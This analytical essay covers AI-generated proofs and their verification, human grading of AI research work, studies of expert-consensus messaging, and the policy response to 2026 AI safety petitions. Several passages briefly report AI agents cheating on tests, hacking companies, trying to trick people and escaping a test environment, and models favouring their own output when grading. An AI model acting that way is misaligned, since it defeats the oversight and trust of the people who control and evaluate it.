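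OpenAI moved much faster with its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, existed the next day. OpenAI published everything on 26 October, eight days after the discovery. LIGO's members spent five months on theirs, and they had no program that could check within a day whether they were right.

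OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the manuscripts, and the experts advised a different approach for each field. OpenAI released the smoothing proof for anyone to explain. It also released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but asked Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to lead a group explaining it. Impagliazzo and Paturi had helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, so they were well placed to tell whether the model had refuted what they meant.

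The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n yes-or-no variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero, so a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n would refute it. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. For example, 2^(n/log log n) is a weaker limit than 2^(n/log n), but either would be enough. The paper's exact limit still has to be checked in the paper itself, because the Lean version doesn't prove it.

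*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out the day after the release that people also have to check what the formal statement means. They did so quickly. Anthropic posted a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had published simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's proof added little certainty about the theorem because Lean had already accepted the first one, but the simpler proofs showed that people had begun to understand why the theorem is true.

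On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP are different, which is an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP are different. Both proofs came with Lean versions that a computer could check, so accepting the theorem didn't depend on one company's word or on agreement among experts. Judging its importance still took an expert, and Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

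### Five physicists and a secret proof

OpenAI's third result of 26 October went badly. Its model had produced a 1,147-page manuscript on quantum field theories, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI announced the result but let five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, decide whether and when to release the manuscript. The physicists first wanted to be convinced that it was correct.

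The experts in all the groups were unpaid volunteers who signed no confidentiality agreements and could publish their own conclusions, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* adds that the groups had to make sure the results credited earlier researchers. But UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that AGMAI had advised against giving chosen people early access at all, arguing that it is unfair to everyone else, lends the reviewers' reputation to the company and lets the company pick friendly reviewers.

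The physicists released the manuscript about a month later, after many complaints. They said they had waited because they felt responsible for checking an important claim before distributing it. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the secrecy had only stopped knowledgeable people from challenging it.

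Woit is right about this. LIGO kept both its claim and its evidence private until the paper was ready, and OPERA released both together. Under either policy, readers can examine the evidence when they first hear the claim. OpenAI published the claim without the evidence, so the headlines ran for a month before critics could answer them. If OpenAI had also waited to announce the proof, the physicists could reasonably have asked for time to check it.

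Woit complained that the physicists' assessments mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the claims in ordinary language. That was the most useful check they could have made, since Lean can't make it. Yet it did not prevent the worst problem. OpenAI had described part of the work as "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particles and forces. Woit objected that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in that theory, and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model. If he is right, OpenAI publicly described a valid proof incorrectly. The physicists could have insisted on approving the announcement as well as the manuscript.

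The arrangement also made other physicists suspicious. In *Getting Access*, Woit passed on rumours that a small group was negotiating privately for early access to the companies' best models, and that some panels at an invitation-only workshop had excluded company staff because participants feared losing their ideas. Researchers who believe these rumours will be less willing to tell a company that its new result resembles their unpublished work.

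### The people who are left to check

Young mathematicians have similar fears. Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that about 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, and 9% thought they had become more likely to. Aaj Tak reports that 76.5% felt less desire to struggle with hard problems, and that some had become reluctant to share unfinished research.

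Mathematicians who are upset about AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. Almost everyone replied before 6 October, so the survey can't show how the mass release affected morale, only that many were already discouraged. Those who leave won't be available to read 722 preprints, and Lean can't replace them, because somebody has to decide which proofs are worth understanding. OpenAI gave the Simons Foundation $5 million for workshops, conferences and programmes on its results. This doesn't give doctoral students careers, though it is the kind of support AGMAI had asked for, through existing nonprofits.

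### When no computer can check the answer

Most claims about AI progress concern work that no proof checker can verify. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, such as analysing a data centre, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

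On Epoch's index of benchmarks, the same two models are roughly tied. A company that quoted only the index could truthfully call them equals, even though an employer who tried both on Epoch's tasks would soon disagree. The graders also noticed that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. A test with fixed answers can easily miss these faults. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on the data-centre task, so the verdict also depends on who the models are compared with.

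These grades are much weaker evidence than a Lean proof. Another organisation might care less about original ideas and give higher marks, and Epoch's staff were grading possible replacements for themselves. But their question is close to the one Anthropic's staff had to answer about automating research, and it's hard to see how anyone could answer it without human judgement. Using an AI model to grade the work wouldn't help yet, because Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that wants to say its model can do a researcher's job could give outside experts a mix of reports by the model and by employees, without telling them which is which, and publish the grades.

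## Do joint statements change opinion or policy?

Outside checks can make a joint claim more reliable, but the public may still ignore it and governments may still do nothing. A statement can change what governments or companies do without changing what the public believes, or the reverse. For example, a minister can act on a statement that few voters have heard of.

### How far a consensus message reaches

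The best-known evidence that expert agreement persuades people comes from research on climate change. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,104 Americans, reported in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Most participants read that 97% of climate scientists think people are causing climate change, and a control group did not. The researchers call perceived agreement a "gateway belief" because someone who learns that scientists agree becomes more convinced that the climate is changing and that people are the cause, then more worried, and finally more supportive of public action.

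The effect shrinks along the way. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points out of 100. Multiplying this through the links that the team estimated gives the following changes, also on 100-point scales:

- Belief that the climate is changing: 12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5
- Belief that people are the cause: 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9
- Worry: 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.5 × 0.07 + 1.9 × 0.13 ≈ 1.25
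- Support for public action: 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.25 × 0.19 ≈ 0.5

So the message added about half a point to support for action. The team randomised who saw the message but not who became worried, so even this estimate assumes that nothing else explains why worry and support rose together.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a much larger experiment, with 10,527 people. Its measure of effect is *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. If answers follow a bell curve, *d* can be converted into the percentage of the control group that a typical reader of the message scores above, which is 50% if the message has no effect.

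| Outcome | *d* | Share of the control group below a typical reader of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The last figure is too close to zero to count as an effect. Van der Linden co-authored the study, so the result did not come from hostile critics. Adding that 88% of experts call climate change a crisis made the message no more effective. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince people. AI experts have not shown even that much agreement. Fewer than 80% of respondents to Field's survey accepted the modest claim that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were a small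 minority of their companies' staff.

Defenders of the gateway model replied with *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which combines nine studies of 12,975 people and does find an effect on support for climate action. The results can both hold, because the meta-analysis adds up small steps like the ones above, and their sum can be real but too small to detect when researchers simply compare two groups.

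Other critics doubt that the model works beyond climate change. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that people who thought scientists agreed about vaccines supported vaccination more, but telling people about the agreement had no significant effect in ten of twelve comparisons. *When experts matter*, a study of 5,087 people in Spain, found that consensus messages changed beliefs about the safety of genetically modified organisms but not about vaccines. Many participants had misconceptions about modified organisms beforehand. Perhaps people are more easily persuaded when they haven't made up their minds, which would give messages about AI a better chance than messages about vaccines.

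Participants may just repeat the number they have read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses two large datasets and argues that participants do correct their beliefs. People may also resent being told what experts think. Rode et al. (2022) point out that researchers had measured this resentment but had not established whether it reduced support for climate policy overall.

### Messages about AI

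Few experiments have tested how hearing that AI experts agree affects public opinion. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) comes closest. It reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement indirectly increased support for AI research by making people more hopeful and more favourable towards AI. Those messages concerned good news, and a warning might not have the same effect.

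Warnings can change the minds of people who come to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard, after which 60% of the listeners who had known little about the subject rated the risk higher and none rated it lower. The paper gives odds of 512 to 1 against this happening by chance, which is the figure for nine people all moving in the same direction, so the group was probably tiny. The self-described experts who changed their ratings all lowered them. After the talk, 96% of respondents agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll, but people who attend a talk on extinction aren't representative of voters.

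Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that such warnings haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the team work for campaigning organisations, so they know the problem well but also have a strategy to promote. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 partly counts against their argument, since a warning about death reached an enormous audience within a day, but it isn't yet clear whether the attention will last.

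The research still lacks an experiment on whether joint statements change opinion, though one would be inexpensive. Researchers could show one group *Pacing the Frontier* with its signers, a second group the same text from a single company, and a third group nothing. They could then ask everyone whether they support specific laws, and ask again a month later. They would learn much more from this than from another poll about how worried people are. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains data from a related experiment, in which 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists and AI companies.

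### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Admitting uncertainty doesn't seem to reduce readers' trust on average, though people who draft joint statements often fear it will. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies individually showed none. Most used invented communicators, though, so the result may not hold for real AI companies, which readers already like or dislike.

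People can also trust a number and its source to different degrees. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source. Numerical ranges also seem to reduce trust less than vague caveats do. Across four experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, stating uncertainty in any form reduced trust in the numbers by 0.34 on the *d* scale, whereas a numerical range reduced it by 0.15.

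Open disagreement among scientists is riskier than admitting gaps in knowledge. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), which covers 48 experiments, most of the negative findings came from those that showed scientists in conflict. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, estimated that disagreement among experts made attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.12) without reducing credibility, and that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (*d* = 0.09).

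Experts who disagree may lose less credibility if they jointly acknowledge that the matter is uncertain. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Experts tended to be seen as less credible when half of them asserted the link and half denied it than when they all agreed that the matter was uncertain. An AI panel could therefore begin with "we agree that nobody can yet predict this reliably" and then give its members' estimates. Leaving out the estimates would be dishonest if the members had firm and opposite views.

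Admitting doubt early can also protect trust if a claim later proves wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports an experiment in which people learned that vaccines worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust fell less among those who had heard at the start that the evidence was uncertain. AI forecasters should expect to need this protection, since events have overtaken so many of their predictions.

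An average effect near zero may still include opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to dislike hedging most when the evidence supports what they already believe. If so, a cautious AI panel might annoy the readers who were already most worried. Publishing dissent still seems worthwhile, because the measured loss of trust is small and a leak would probably reduce trust more.

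### What followed the 2023 statements

The pause letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but no leading company announced one. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Some lawmakers did respond to the letter. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act wrote a letter of their own, which rejected some of the pause letter's more alarming claims, agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and asked for a world summit. Their letter shows that the pause letter influenced what politicians said, but it did not prompt the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

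The extinction statement of May 2023 has a better record. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in October, a week before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Countries including the United States and China signed a declaration there, and the summit led to the first International AI Safety Report.

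But Sunak had already met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before the statement appeared, and the White House had met company leaders earlier that month. ChatGPT had also made AI a political subject by then. It is also hard to isolate a statement's effect in surveys. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares officials' answers from 2022 and 2023, but a change between those years could come from ChatGPT as easily as from a letter. The statement probably made it more respectable for leaders to mention extinction, but it didn't secure lasting rules. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety results with the government in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

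### What followed *Pacing the Frontier*

Many people acted on AI in the months around the 2026 petition, which makes it easy to credit the petition with too much.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Link to the petition |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | None known, and the bill came first |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | |
| 3 September | Five state legislators ask companies to agree on a pace | Similar words, but a different stated reason |
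| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | Amodei had signed, and the essay's title echoes the petition |
| Autumn | Trump rejects global control of AI at the United Nations | Opposes the kind of international effort it requested |
| September to November | The United States and China discuss AI | Similar subject, but no known link |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes agreed limits on capability | An OpenAI signer had suggested the idea a week earlier |

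Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), so a petition published five days later can't have prompted it. The bill would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models and would let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Vísir's *Vilja tryggja að hægt sé að óvirkja gervigreindina* reports that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in was the deciding factor for the sponsors. Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) adds that Lieu also cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

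Vísir lists the AI Policy Network among the bill's supporters, and the group's head of policy had talked to many of the petition's signers. The bill and the petition may therefore have shared advisers, but that isn't evidence that either led to the other.

The state legislators came closer to the petition's language. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote of "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development". The phrase was new enough that they probably borrowed it from the petition, directly or through the news. But they attributed their urgency to AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people. They also wanted AI companies to negotiate a framework at once, whereas the petition had asked for help from the US government. The incidents may have caused their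 concern, and the petition may have influenced how they worded it.

Agreement among company leaders didn't persuade President Trump. After Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with Amodei in September, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Days later, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a different shutdown bill, ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports. Trump then told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, according to Infocom.

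Trump nevertheless discussed AI with President Xi in Shenzhen in November and said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This is closer to what the signers wanted, but Trump gave no details, and both governments had their own reasons to fear an accident.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has the most plausible connection to a joint statement, the July petition. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and that a company prove its safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, lists the petition among the earlier calls on which the proposal builds. Pachocki, who signed the petition, had published the idea the week before the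 proposal. But Pachocki might have proposed it without the petition, and between the petition and the proposal, an agent's escape from a test environment had led OpenAI to pause some training.

OpenAI's proposal is more specific than the petition about how to measure progress. It would use "perplexity", which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The petition for better tools has so far led mainly to further proposals.

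### Marketing, self-interest and cheap talk

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that the product is powerful, so critics suspect that warnings are advertisements. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that consensus messages inform people about climate scientists as well as about the climate. A petition could similarly benefit an AI company by making it look responsible, even if the petition changed nobody's view of AI.

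Marketing is a poor explanation for some signers, though. The 267 anonymous employees on the first list got no publicity, and many named signers work for competing companies. Employees who own shares could still gain if the warnings impressed investors. If the warnings are mainly marketing, companies should issue fewer of them once they start to frighten customers and attract investigators. If they are sincere, companies should keep issuing them even then, and employees should express similar fears in anonymous polls and internal messages.

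The suspicion about regulation is more serious. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would ruin them. They probably never have, but large companies do sometimes support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, backed a 2009 law that gave the government power to regulate tobacco, and competitors complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead. Cigarettes were still dangerous, so we can't judge whether a company's warning is true by its motive. But a possible motive is a good reason to read the proposed rules closely.

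Some proposals could favour large companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises a federal scheme that gives "trusted partners" early access to powerful models without published criteria for which firms qualify. Officials could choose companies they already know. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns of another problem, that companies might meet a government minimum and stop competing on safety.

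On the other side, some of the petition's signers warned against favouring a few large firms, as Business Standard notes. The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July, would base its audit requirements on a developer's revenue and resources, which should spare newcomers the heaviest costs. Company lobbying on bills like this is a better test of motives than any petition. A company that wants protection from rivals should prefer licences that every developer needs, while one that mainly fears catastrophe should accept strict audits of itself and exemptions for small firms. This is why Bores's accusation that OpenAI worked against outside audits matters. OpenAI's lobbying records and proposed amendments could help to settle it.

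Finally, critics say that people give up nothing by signing. This is mostly true when the signer's own chief executive supports the petition, and it limits what a signature can prove. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive sincerely wants a slowdown. If 90% of sincere executives and 80% of insincere ones would sign a petition, a signature raises that chance only to 53%. If 40% of sincere executives but only 4% of insincere ones would pause an expensive training run, a pause raises it to 91%.

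OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A pause is better evidence than a signature, but the escaped agent gave the company other reasons to stop, including its own security. Outsiders could judge how much the pause set OpenAI back if the company published how long it lasted, how much computing power went unused and which releases it delayed.
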